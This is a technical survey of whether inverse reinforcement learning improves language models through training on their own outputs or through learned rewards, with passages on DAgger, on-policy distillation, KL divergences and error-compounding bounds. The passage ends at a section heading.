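# Whether inverse reinforcement learning improves language models through on-policy training or through recovered rewards

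## What inverse reinforcement learning changes compared with supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, often on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that a person or a stronger model wrote. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard way to use demonstrations, raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the demonstrated answer. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) uses the same data to learn a reward, a score under which the demonstrated answers do well, and then trains the model to score highly.

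Inverse RL sometimes improves a model that has already been through SFT. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, after SFT on a collection of dialogues. Two rounds of inverse RL on the same dialogues raised its score to 6.60. Researchers give two explanations for gains like this. One is that inverse RL trains the model on text it wrote itself, so it learns to cope with its own mistakes. The other is that the learned reward captures something about the task that the model doesn't learn by imitation.

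### Text generation as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation in these terms. The state is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and all tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the new state is always the old prefix with that token appended. For example, given the prefix "The color of the sky", the model picks "is", which makes the prefix "The color of the sky is", and then picks "blue". The horizon is the number of decisions, in this case 2.

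In text generation, the same prefix and token always produce the same next prefix by a known rule, whereas a robot's next position depends on friction and other things its designers know imperfectly. But the text-generation setup doesn't include a reward, such as points for choosing "blue".

SFT does without one. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y of T tokens, the log-probability of the answer under the model π splits into a sum:

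log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

SFT adjusts the model's parameters to maximize this sum, averaged over the demonstrations. Roboticists call the same procedure behavioural cloning. Every term in the sum conditions on a demonstrated prefix. Suppose the model gives "was" a higher probability than "is", but the demonstration has "is". SFT raises the probability of "is", then trains the model to predict the second token from "The color of the sky is". It doesn't train the model to continue from "was", although the model will sometimes have to do so in use. This mismatch between the prefixes in training and in use is called exposure bias.

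### One round of adversarial inverse RL

The adversarial form of inverse RL goes back to Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, who built it for simulated robots. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, describe a recent and fairly bare version for language models. It uses two of them, a generator and a judge (elsewhere called a discriminator). One round goes like this:

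1. The generator receives a prompt, for instance two four-digit numbers to multiply. It writes some reasoning and a final answer, and does so several times over.
2. The judge trains on a mixture of demonstrated and generated answers. It receives the prompt and one answer, never the reasoning, and outputs a single letter: A for a demonstration, B for the generator's work. An ordinary classification loss corrects it.
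3. The judge's probability for A becomes the reward. Answers in the wrong format get zero.
4. The generator updates through GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

If four answers receive rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the mean is 0.25 and the normalised values are about −0.7, −0.7, −0.2 and +1.7. The update then makes the fourth answer and its reasoning more likely, and the other three answers less likely. A penalty keeps the generator from moving far from its starting point.

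The round then repeats with the new generator. Repetition matters because the judge's easy cues stop working as the generator improves. If early answers are too long, the judge can sort by length alone, but once the generator corrects the length, the judge has to find some other difference. Bou and colleagues hope this produces a curriculum that runs from surface features to the properties that make an answer good. They also skip the judge's updates when its accuracy passes a threshold, since a judge that rejects every generated answer with equal confidence gives the generator little to learn from.

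Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the reward step from a likelihood. Fix a reward r, and let β be the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. The best policy is then the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Now look for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient for the reward's parameters is

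(1/β) × [average of ∇r over demonstrated answers − average of ∇r over the model's answers]

Each reward update raises the reward on demonstrations and lowers it on the model's current answers. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, the two effects cancel and the reward stops changing. The derivation starts from the likelihood of the demonstrations, which SFT also maximises, so it is less obvious why the two methods should give different results.

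### What changes at the same time

Replacing SFT with this loop alters at least five things.

The prefixes change, from demonstrated text to the model's own.

In SFT, the training target is the next demonstrated token, whereas inverse reinforcement learning trains the generator on a score from a second network. That network is usually a pretrained language model, and in some of the runs by Bou and colleagues it is larger than the generator. Its scores can therefore reflect knowledge that the demonstrations do not contain.

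Inverse RL can also assign credit differently. SFT scores each token on whether it matches the demonstration, while a score for the whole answer also credits a token for what it led to. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) rightly treats this as separate from the change of prefixes, because a method can take account of later tokens while conditioning only on demonstrated text. The way credit is assigned can determine whether inverse RL outperforms SFT. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. SFT reached 70.1% accuracy. Inverse RL reached 85.8% when the learned reward scored only the end of each solution, and 38.4% when it scored every token.

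A fourth change is the divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the demonstrator's. SFT minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which becomes large when the model gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator does. This pushes the model to cover everything in the data. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) points out that this applies to whole responses as well as single tokens, because matching complete responses under forward KL yields exactly the SFT loss. Reverse KL instead penalises text that the demonstrator would be unlikely to write. If half the demonstrations are terse and half are chatty, and the model cannot produce both styles well, forward KL still pushes it to produce both, while reverse KL lets it produce only one. Some adversarial methods minimise reverse KL, and Ho and Ermon's minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric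 measure related to KL.

Finally, the inverse reinforcement learning loop has negative examples. It takes answers the model produces and lowers the probability of those that score poorly. Under SFT, a token absent from the demonstrations loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

Experiments on reasoning models often add a sixth difference. Cai and colleagues train their SFT baseline to answer immediately after the question, while their inverse RL model reasons first, so any gain over that baseline includes the benefit of reasoning itself. They also ran SFT on rationales that the base model wrote, which partly controls for this. Fanconi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving SFT full reasoning traces. But their inverse RL method counts one of the model's own traces as good when its final answer matches the demonstrated one, so it uses the demonstrated answers to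 check correctness, which SFT does not do.

Any of these causes, or several together, could explain a better score for inverse RL. Robotics researchers faced the same difficulty earlier. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) wrote that "multiple factors of variation" hid the reason why inverse RL beat behavioural cloning. To remove one factor, they rewrote the reward of AIRL, an adversarial method, so that it minimised forward KL instead of reverse KL, and changed nothing else. With four demonstrations on a simulated running robot, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and the forward-KL version 7,924, so the direction of the divergence could not explain the gap between cloning and AIRL. They attributed the gap to AIRL's matching of the states that the expert visits.

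Both adversarial versions, however, learned a discriminator and trained on their own behaviour, so the experiment rules out neither of the two main explanations. In the same results, DAgger, which learns no reward but has the expert label the states the learner visits, scored 8,418 with 32 demonstrations, against 8,347 for AIRL. This suggests that, for that robot, training on the states the learner visited was sufficient, given a good enough signal. It is only a hint for language models, and DAgger could consult the expert during training, which inverse RL cannot.

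### A grid of methods

Two of the changes correspond to the two explanations: training the model on its own samples and learning a reward. A method can make either change, both, or neither, which gives four combinations.

| | No learned reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated text only | SFT | Offline inverse RL |
| Model's own samples | On-policy distillation | Adversarial inverse RL |

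On-policy distillation trains a student model on text the student generated, using a teacher model's token probabilities as targets. Offline inverse RL infers a reward from the demonstrations without sampling from the model. Wulfmeier and colleagues use a version that amounts to the SFT loss plus a term tying each token's probability to the estimated values of the prefixes before and after it.

The bottom row should beat the top row in both columns if the gains come from training on the model's own samples, and the right column should beat the left in both rows if they come from the learned reward. Real comparisons don't separate the two factors this cleanly. On-policy distillation needs a teacher whose probabilities one can read, which provides far more information than a file of answers. Other methods don't fit neatly into one cell. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) samples from the model to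 get negative examples but trains no separate reward network, since its reward is implicit in the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the old one's. In the MT-Bench comparison by Zeng and colleagues, SPIN rose to 6.16 after one round, close to the 6.33 of inverse RL at the same stage, then fell to 3.29 after the second.

### The two explanations and what depends on them

Cai and colleagues give the simplest on-policy explanation, that training a model on text it generates itself improves its performance in use by narrowing the mismatch between training and use. Zeng and colleagues add the classical concern that the losses of behavioural cloning can grow with the square of the horizon, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states and further mistakes.

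In a fuller version of the argument, the learned reward has a secondary role. Demonstrations contain no targets for prefixes that no demonstrator wrote, so training on those prefixes requires another way to grade the model's continuations. The learned reward provides this by giving lower scores to continuations that look less like the demonstrations. It can grade as many as needed, since generating more requires only computation. On this account, inverse RL can correct exposure bias, but there is no reason to expect it to surpass the demonstrations, because the reward still uses them as the standard of comparison. Rewards learned from human preferences differ in this respect, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Even with those rewards, part of the gain may come from training on the model's own text.

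On-policy training may have little exposure bias to correct in language models. A model can often recover from an odd word, whereas a car that drifts out of its lane tends to drift further.

Other researchers credit the recovered reward. Zeng and colleagues argue that a model of the expert's reward supports sensible decisions in situations the demonstrations never covered, where a model that only imitates has no objective to guide it. Fanconi and colleagues similarly object that SFT offers no explicit way to compare alternative reasoning steps. Bou and colleagues found that training on the judge's score alone could match training on exact correctness in arithmetic, code and chemistry tasks, and they infer that the judge had learned the structure of the task.

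On-policy distillation addresses distribution shift without learning a reward, and offline inverse RL learns a reward without sampling from the model. Zeng and colleagues therefore seem too quick to combine the two explanations when they write that inverse RL reduces distribution shift by modelling the expert's reward. Their review also cites recent theory in which behaviour cloning does not get worse as sequences get longer, provided that training minimises its loss exactly, so it is disputed whether cloning's error grows quadratically with length. In 2016, Ho and Ermon wrote that compounding error is not a problem for inverse RL because its cost function ranks whole trajectories, but a few lines later they asked why one should learn a cost function at all if the aim is to imitate.

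The answer affects how much compute developers need, because adversarial inverse RL requires continual sampling and usually a second large model. If the improvement comes from training on the model's own samples, a developer with a suitable teacher could use distillation instead. If it comes from the recovered reward, the offline version might be enough, with far less compute.

Whether the improvement comes from on-policy training or from the recovered reward affects what researchers have when training ends. If the reward really described the task, they could inspect it for things the demonstrators never intended, reuse it to train another model, or test how it scores dangerous behaviour before training a model on it. Sun and van der Schaar stress that it can also filter a model's answers when the model is in use. If the improvement came only from training on the model's own samples, researchers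 would have a better model but no such reward.

The presence of a trained judge does not settle whether inverse reinforcement learning helps through on-policy training or through recovered rewards. If the generator matched the demonstrations perfectly, the best possible judge would give every answer a probability of one half of being a demonstration, so its score would carry no information about the task.

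## Training on the model's own outputs without a learned reward

If inverse RL helps because the model trains on its own outputs, a method that does this without learning a reward should bring much of the same benefit. Robotics researchers built such a method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in 2010 to fix a weakness of behavioural cloning. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, so researchers can use it to measure how much training on a model's own samples contributes.

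### How small errors can add up to a large loss

Suppose that a task takes T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and that a cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability e, averaged over the steps, in the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²e.

Until its first mistake, the policy visits only states the expert would also visit, so its known error rate, e, applies. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is therefore at most Te. After a mistake, the policy may reach states that never appear in the demonstrations, where its error rate could be anything. In the worst case, it incurs the full loss of 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in total. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this loss gives Te × T = T²e.

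With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is 10, and a policy can lose this much. If a policy gets the first action wrong 10% of the time and otherwise never errs on the expert's path, its error rate averages 0.001 over the 100 steps. If a wrong first action ruins all 100 steps, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the same errors are spread evenly across the steps, the expected loss is at most about 4.9, because a first mistake comes about halfway through on average.

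*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger, cites an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text. Its formula fits a learner that should repeat the previous symbol, 0 or 1, but flips it with probability e. After one flip, every symbol is wrong until another flip undoes it. With e = 0.001 and 100 symbols, the learner makes about 4.7 mistakes on average when it works from its own output, and 0.1 when it is always given the correct previous symbol. However, the bound counts disagreements with the expert, while SFT minimises log loss, and researchers dispute whether the quadratic growth carries over.

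### Recoverability and DAgger

The cost of a mistake depends on how easily a competent agent could recover from it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define a recoverability parameter

μ = the maximum, over states x, actions a and steps h, of Q(x, expert's action) − Q(x, a)

where Q(x, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state x at step h and letting the expert choose every later action. In other words, μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A driver who drifts slightly on a wide, empty road loses almost nothing, so μ is small there, but it is large beside a cliff.

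Ross and Bagnell's proof technique uses μ to get a better bound. It considers runs in which the learner takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest, from t = 0, where the expert takes every step, to t = T, where the learner does. Raising t by one hands a single action from the expert to the learner, in a state that the learner reached by itself. This loses nothing if the two agree on the action and at most μ if they disagree. Over all T handovers, the loss is at most μTe. With μ = 2, T = 100 and e = 0.001, that is 0.2, compared with 10 under the earlier bound.

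But e means something different in the two bounds. In T²e it is the error rate on the expert's states, and in μTe it is the error rate on the learner's own states. A cloned policy might err 0.1% of the time on the expert's states and half the time on its own, in which case μTe = 100 and the new bound is useless. The learner needs training that keeps its error rate low in the states it visits itself, and DAgger provides this:

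1. The expert performs the task several times, and a first policy trains on these demonstrations.
2. The current policy performs the task. This takes it to states of its own, some of which result from its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The labelled states join the dataset, alongside all the earlier ones.
5. A new policy trains on the whole dataset, and the process returns to step 2.

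At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, since a poor policy would otherwise fill the dataset with states that later policies never visit.

Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μT, the total cost of at least one of the policies exceeds the expert's by at most μTe plus a constant that does not grow with T. The term e is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states visited in all the rounds. The comparison of 10 with 0.2 therefore assumes that the learner can imitate the expert as accurately in its own states as in the expert's. A small network may be less accurate in its own states because it has to fit more kinds of states.

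Under these conditions, DAgger prevents errors from compounding by using expert labels on the learner's own states, without a learned reward. Inverse RL has only a fixed set of demonstrations and no expert to query, so it must use a learned reward in place of those labels. A person could provide the labels instead, but would have to label every token in every sample, and do so again after each model update. Foster and colleagues note that querying an expert this way is costly or impossible in many applications.

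How much DAgger can improve on cloning in text also depends on how the task gives reward. In general, cloning loses at most on the order of RTe, where R is the largest possible total reward, and DAgger loses at most on the order of μTe. If every step earns reward, R equals T and cloning's bound grows with T². A mathematics problem with one final answer has R = 1, so DAgger's bound is smaller only if μ is below 1. If the most harmful wrong token lowered the expert's chance of finishing correctly from 90% to 85%, μ would be 0.05 and DAgger's bound would be 20 times smaller than cloning's. But because μ is a maximum, a single token that the expert can't correct later, such as a digit of the final answer, brings it close to 1. The typical harm from a wrong token is probably a more useful measure for language models, and it depends on whether the expert can repair a flawed text.

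### On-policy distillation as DAgger with a teacher model

A larger language model can serve as the expert because it can give next-token probabilities for any prefix, including one it would never have written. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) treats distillation as imitation learning with an interactive expert and bases generalised knowledge distillation (GKD) on this idea.

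In GKD, the teacher gives the student a full distribution over tokens at each prefix, whereas DAgger's expert gives only one action. The student also trains on fresh samples instead of accumulating old ones as DAgger does. DAgger's guarantee extends to other algorithms whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Training on fresh samples can meet this condition when the loss is convex, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theory is at best a guide to how GKD behaves.

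Agarwal and colleagues' basic on-policy method minimises the forward KL divergence at each prefix. Many later versions use the reverse KL, which turns the procedure into reinforcement learning. Write π(v) for the student's probability of token v after some prefix, and ρ(v) for the teacher's. The reverse KL is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(v) [log π(v) − log ρ(v)]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Differentiating with respect to the student's parameters gives two terms. One of them is the sum of ∇π(v), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇π(v) = π(v) ∇log π(v), the other term is

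∇KL = Σ π(v) [log π(v) − log ρ(v)] ∇log π(v)

This is an average over tokens that the student samples. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, also samples an action and then changes its log-probability in proportion to the reward. Minimising the reverse KL is therefore the same as running REINFORCE with the reward

r(v) = log ρ(v) − log π(v)

as Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, set out. Suppose that after "The color of the sky" the student gives "was" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1. If the student samples "was", the reward is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6. If the student gives "is" 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, sampling "is" earns about +1.1.

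Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses this reward in ordinary reinforcement learning code. Many reinforcement learning runs already penalise distance from a reference model, so adopting the reward can take a one-line change that replaces the reference model with the teacher.

On-policy distillation has a reward, but the developer gets it from an existing teacher network instead of inferring it from demonstrations. The reward also changes as the student changes, and it is zero for every token once the student matches the teacher, however badly the teacher performs the task. If the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities, they can train a discriminator to provide a similar signal, but the discriminator is then a learned reward.

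These methods usually treat the sampled prefixes as fixed when they compute an update, so a token gets no credit for the prefixes it leads to. An experimenter can therefore isolate the effect of the prefixes by changing them and keeping the rest of the method the same. Switching from SFT to inverse RL does not allow this.

### Experiments that change only who writes the prefixes

The best-known results do not isolate the effect of training on the model's own outputs. Thinking Machines Lab used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, and the lab estimates that SFT would have needed around 2 million prompts in total to reach the same score. Besides introducing the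 model's own samples, the switch from SFT to distillation changed the teacher, replaced single target tokens with the teacher's probabilities and reversed the KL divergence, and any of these changes could have contributed to the gain.

The source of the prefixes and the direction of the KL tend to change together. This is because the KL between whole answers splits into token-level KLs in the same direction, averaged over prefixes written by the teacher for forward KL and by the student for reverse KL. When the KL is computed token by token, however, either source can be combined with either direction. Zhao and colleagues point out that student prefixes with forward KL match DAgger most closely, since the student chooses the states and the teacher supplies labels for ordinary supervised learning.

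In an early test of such combinations, GKD, Agarwal and colleagues tried five divergences and three data mixtures, in which the student wrote none, half or all of the text. The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million to 800 million. Training on the student's own text improved the initial student 2.1 times as much as standard distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. For summarisation and arithmetic, the on-policy runs and one of the standard methods, supervised distillation on a fixed dataset, both used forward KL. The direction of the KL therefore cannot explain the difference between those two. The students were tiny by current standards and already weak after SFT.

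Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations on newer models, using Qwen3 teachers with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a student with 0.6 billion. They trained the student on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, using either the first 128 tokens of each answer or up to 4,096. The table shows the student's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, after training with the 4-billion-parameter teacher.

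| Who wrote the prefixes | Divergence | Trained on 128 tokens | Trained on 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward KL | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| Student | Forward KL | 34.3% | 46.4% |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 41.3% | 43.5% |
| Student | Reverse KL | 42.7% | 47.4% |

Student prefixes add about 4 points when answers are long, whichever divergence the student trains on, but when answers are short they help slightly under reverse KL and hurt under forward KL. Averaged over both teachers and four benchmarks, the advantage of student prefixes was 3.55 points at 4,096 tokens and close to zero at 128. Exposure bias would produce this pattern, because a student has little chance to drift from the teacher's text in 128 tokens. The longer runs also gave the student far more supervision per step, but that applies equally to both kinds of prefixes.

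Many of the students trained with reverse KL on long answers kept writing until they hit the evaluation limit of 8,192 tokens, a serious flaw that isn't visible in the accuracy figures. This happened with both kinds of prefixes, so the divergence seems to be responsible. With the smaller teacher, the student trained on its own prefixes with forward KL was almost as accurate and averaged about 2,000 tokens on MATH500.

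Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found less support for on-policy training. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, using medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They separately varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the prefixes, the KL direction and the learning rate, with three random seeds for each combination. The best average accuracy was 72% with student prefixes and 73% with teacher prefixes. Accuracy was 71–73% with forward KL, for both kinds of prefix and both learning rates, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

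They also tested the common claim that a model forgets less when trained on its own text. At the lower learning rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at the higher rate it fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of where the prefixes came from. Comparing methods at different learning rates could easily make a benefit of smaller updates look like a benefit of training on the model's own samples.

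The gradients suggest why the two divergences behave differently. For each token's logit (the number that the model converts into a probability), the forward-KL gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. It lies between −1 and 1 and is non-zero wherever the models disagree, so the student can learn from almost any prefix. The reverse-KL gradient has the student's probability as a factor and includes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. It vanishes for good tokens to which the student gives almost no probability, and it can become very large for tokens to which the student gives high probability and the teacher almost none. With reverse KL, what the student learns therefore depends much more on which prefixes it sees.

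To check this, Piskorz and colleagues mixed the two models' probabilities to generate prefixes ranging from strongly teacher-like to strongly student-like. Students trained with forward KL scored above 80% on Countdown across the whole range. With reverse KL and the lower learning rate, student-like text worked much better. In one forward-KL run, the student learned well even though its own samples were mostly incoherent for part of training. Practice at recovering from realistic mistakes seems unlikely to explain that. From the teacher's probabilities, the student probably learned something general that it could have learned from many kinds of text.

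Even so, training on their own text clearly helped students in one test. Piskorz and colleagues trained the students on Countdown puzzles with three numbers, then tested them on puzzles with four. Students that had trained on more of their own text did 10–15% better under both divergences. Because the gain appears with either loss, it is probably the study's best evidence that the students' own samples caused an improvement. But the advantage did not reliably last through a further 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, and the best results after that stage came from students that had trained on teacher text.

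The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In the main experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the teachers' answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens, about the length at which Zhao and colleagues found a tie. When Piskorz and colleagues moved to mathematics answers averaging 622 tokens, student prefixes with reverse KL did best at the lower learning rate. They ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive.

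*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) fits this pattern less well. Its Qwen3 student, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained only on the beginnings of answers, yet using the student's own samples helped a good deal. Those samples improved the student with either forward or reverse KL, and most with reverse KL. Existing text gave mild gains with reverse KL, but with forward KL it often left the student worse than before training. That text came from OpenThoughts-3, a public collection written by a different reasoning model, QwQ-32B, so the poor results may partly reflect a poor match between that model's text and this student.

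A student may not need to train on its own samples even when exposure bias is real. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) measured exposure bias as the student's divergence from the teacher on student prefixes minus its divergence on teacher prefixes. They then trained only on teacher text, using a target that mixed the token the teacher had written with the teacher's full distribution. Compared with the full distribution alone, the mixture made the student fit the teacher less well on teacher text, but it reduced exposure bias by more than it worsened that fit. They explain that some tokens have to be exactly right, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and that the single-token target discourages the student from giving probability to alternatives there. Across seven pairs of models, versions of this method beat on-policy baselines with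 about a tenth of the training compute.

Computation matters in the other comparisons too. Zhao and colleagues matched the number of training steps, but using student prefixes requires generating new text and computing new teacher probabilities throughout training, while a developer can store and reuse teacher prefixes. When they compared the methods by computation instead, in the 128-token setting with reverse KL, teacher prefixes reached about 38–40% on MATH500 with substantially less computation than student prefixes needed.

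### Whether the teacher corrects the student or continues its mistakes

DAgger's expert chooses a good action from whatever state the learner has reached. A language model instead predicts the likely next text, which after a wrong step often continues the mistake.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which can solve the problem itself, gave low probability to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, so training would make the student less likely to produce them. The final wrong answer got almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding tokens. A reward that checked the answer would have marked it as wrong but would not have shown where the reasoning failed.

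Piskorz and colleagues saw a similar effect with language. They told a teacher to reason in Spanish and trained students that normally answered in English. Most of the students switched almost entirely to Spanish, but those trained on their own text with reverse KL largely stayed in English. The researchers hypothesize that the teacher, despite its instructions, still gives English continuations a fair probability after an English prefix, and that reverse KL lets the student keep producing them.

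*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a teacher model continues a student's long reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter student began solutions to AIME problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher took over after prefixes of various lengths. The longer the student's prefix, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. The teacher's highest next-token probability also fell, but it stayed much higher when the teacher continued its own text. These results suggest that even the teacher often can't recover from a long student prefix. The test is close to a direct measurement of recoverability, but it measures the effect of many student tokens, while μ concerns only one.

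The weaker guidance may affect training. In the same study, on-policy distillation improved as the maximum answer length rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off near 16,000 and got worse at 39,000. The study had no matching runs on teacher text, so the student's own samples may still have been the better choice at those lengths. Liu and colleagues argue that when the teacher becomes uncertain, the remaining signal reinforces what the student already does. The reward formula implies the opposite, because if log ρ(v) is the same for every token the student might write, the reward is highest for the student's least likely tokens, which flattens its distribution. Either way, the reward doesn't show which token is right. Their remedy gives extra reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident, and it improved a 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 2.57 points across six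 benchmarks.

Some of the trouble comes from the loss and would arise on any prefix. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a student with the reverse-KL reward on a toy problem with 80 possible tokens and no prefixes. The student's top choice changed about 7 times during training when the teacher gave some tokens clearly higher probability than the rest, compared with 84 times when the teacher's probability was spread widely. In real models, they kept the student's own samples and added forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain, which raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1 to 2 points.

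*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the teacher's difficulty with student text "reversed exposure bias", but its measurements are weaker evidence for it than the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Wang, Yan and colleagues found that the teacher consistently gives the student's tokens a lower probability than the student does. This must be true on average for any two models that differ, because the average gap in log-probability is the reverse KL, which is never negative. They also found that the teacher's predictions after student text and after teacher text differ more as the text gets longer. The same would happen with two equally good solutions, since different solutions need different next tokens.

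When the student's text strays too far, the method returns to the last sound step and has the teacher write a correct continuation from there. It then joins the student's mistake, a transition and the teacher's correction into one training text, so the student trains on an example of noticing and fixing an error. This improved reasoning performance by roughly 3% on average. DAgger would supply such examples by default, because its expert always labels a bad state with a good action.

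Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student only on mathematics problems it solved at most three-quarters of the time. They selected 1,034 such problems and used 904 for training, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student's divergence from the teacher kept falling during training, but its accuracy on other problems did not improve. All eight configurations they counted got worse, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.0078. The same code raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier, grade-school problems from 43.6% to 48.2%. They conclude that on-policy distillation works when most of the student's prefixes are correct but can reinforce errors when most are wrong.

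That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Much of the testing used AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, and the untrained student scored anywhere from 40.0% to 46.7% on repeated runs. A lucky baseline run would make every configuration compared with it look worse, so the eight results may not be independent. The control experiment also changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty of the problems all at once. Two of the eight configurations were not on-policy distillation. One imitated reference solutions, and the other used reinforcement learning on correct answers with no teacher. Excluding these two and a third from the same separate set of experiments raises the probability to 0.063. If the student also got worse when it was rewarded for correct answers, the teacher's tendency to continue mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

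## Whether errors compound in next-token prediction

The on-policy explanation only works if SFT leaves errors that training on the model's own samples can fix. In the classical analysis, the error of a model trained on demonstrations can grow with the square of the answer's length. Foster and colleagues redid that analysis for log loss, the loss that SFT minimises, and found that, under one strong assumption, longer answers don't need more demonstrations.

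### A guarantee that does not depend on length

Suppose that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Let Π be the set of models that SFT can choose from, assumed finite for simplicity. SFT picks the model that gives the n demonstrations the highest total log-probability. Since an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, this is maximum likelihood estimation of a distribution over whole answers, and standard statistical results limit how far the estimate can be from the demonstrator's distribution.

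Those results use the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over answers to a prompt, it is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no answer is possible under both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model that SFT picks satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of models in the set and D² is averaged over prompts. The length of the answers doesn't appear. If log(|Π|/δ) is 20, which corresponds to about 5 million models and δ = 0.01, then 4,000 demonstrations give D² ≤ 40/4,000 = 0.01, so the distance D is at most 0.1. This holds for answers of ten tokens or ten thousand, provided that the set of models stays the same and still contains the demonstrator.

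The distance D limits how much reward the model can lose. If the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a prompt, the model loses at most 4RD², where R is the largest possible total reward. In the example, with R = 1, it loses at most 0.04.

The classical argument gives a worse result because it starts from the error rate per token. With the same data, that rate would be roughly 20/4,000 = 0.005. Multiplying by a length of 100 gives a 50% chance of at least one mistake, and multiplying again by R gives the loss. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of at least one mistake directly, at 4D², or 4%. Until their first disagreement, the model and the demonstrator have written the same text, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same on the model's text as on the demonstrator's. The proof counts everything as lost once a mistake occurs, so it doesn't assume that the model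 can recover.

A learner that counts wrong tokens instead of using log loss does about as well if the demonstrator and all the candidate models are deterministic and the learner gets the count down to zero on the demonstrations. Log loss is less sensitive to training that stops short of the best model, but the bound measures the shortfall over a whole answer. A model that falls short by 0.001 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token falls short by 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. That alone adds 2 to the bound on D², making it useless. Answer length can therefore matter again when training is imperfect.

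### Demonstrators who vary, and what querying them adds

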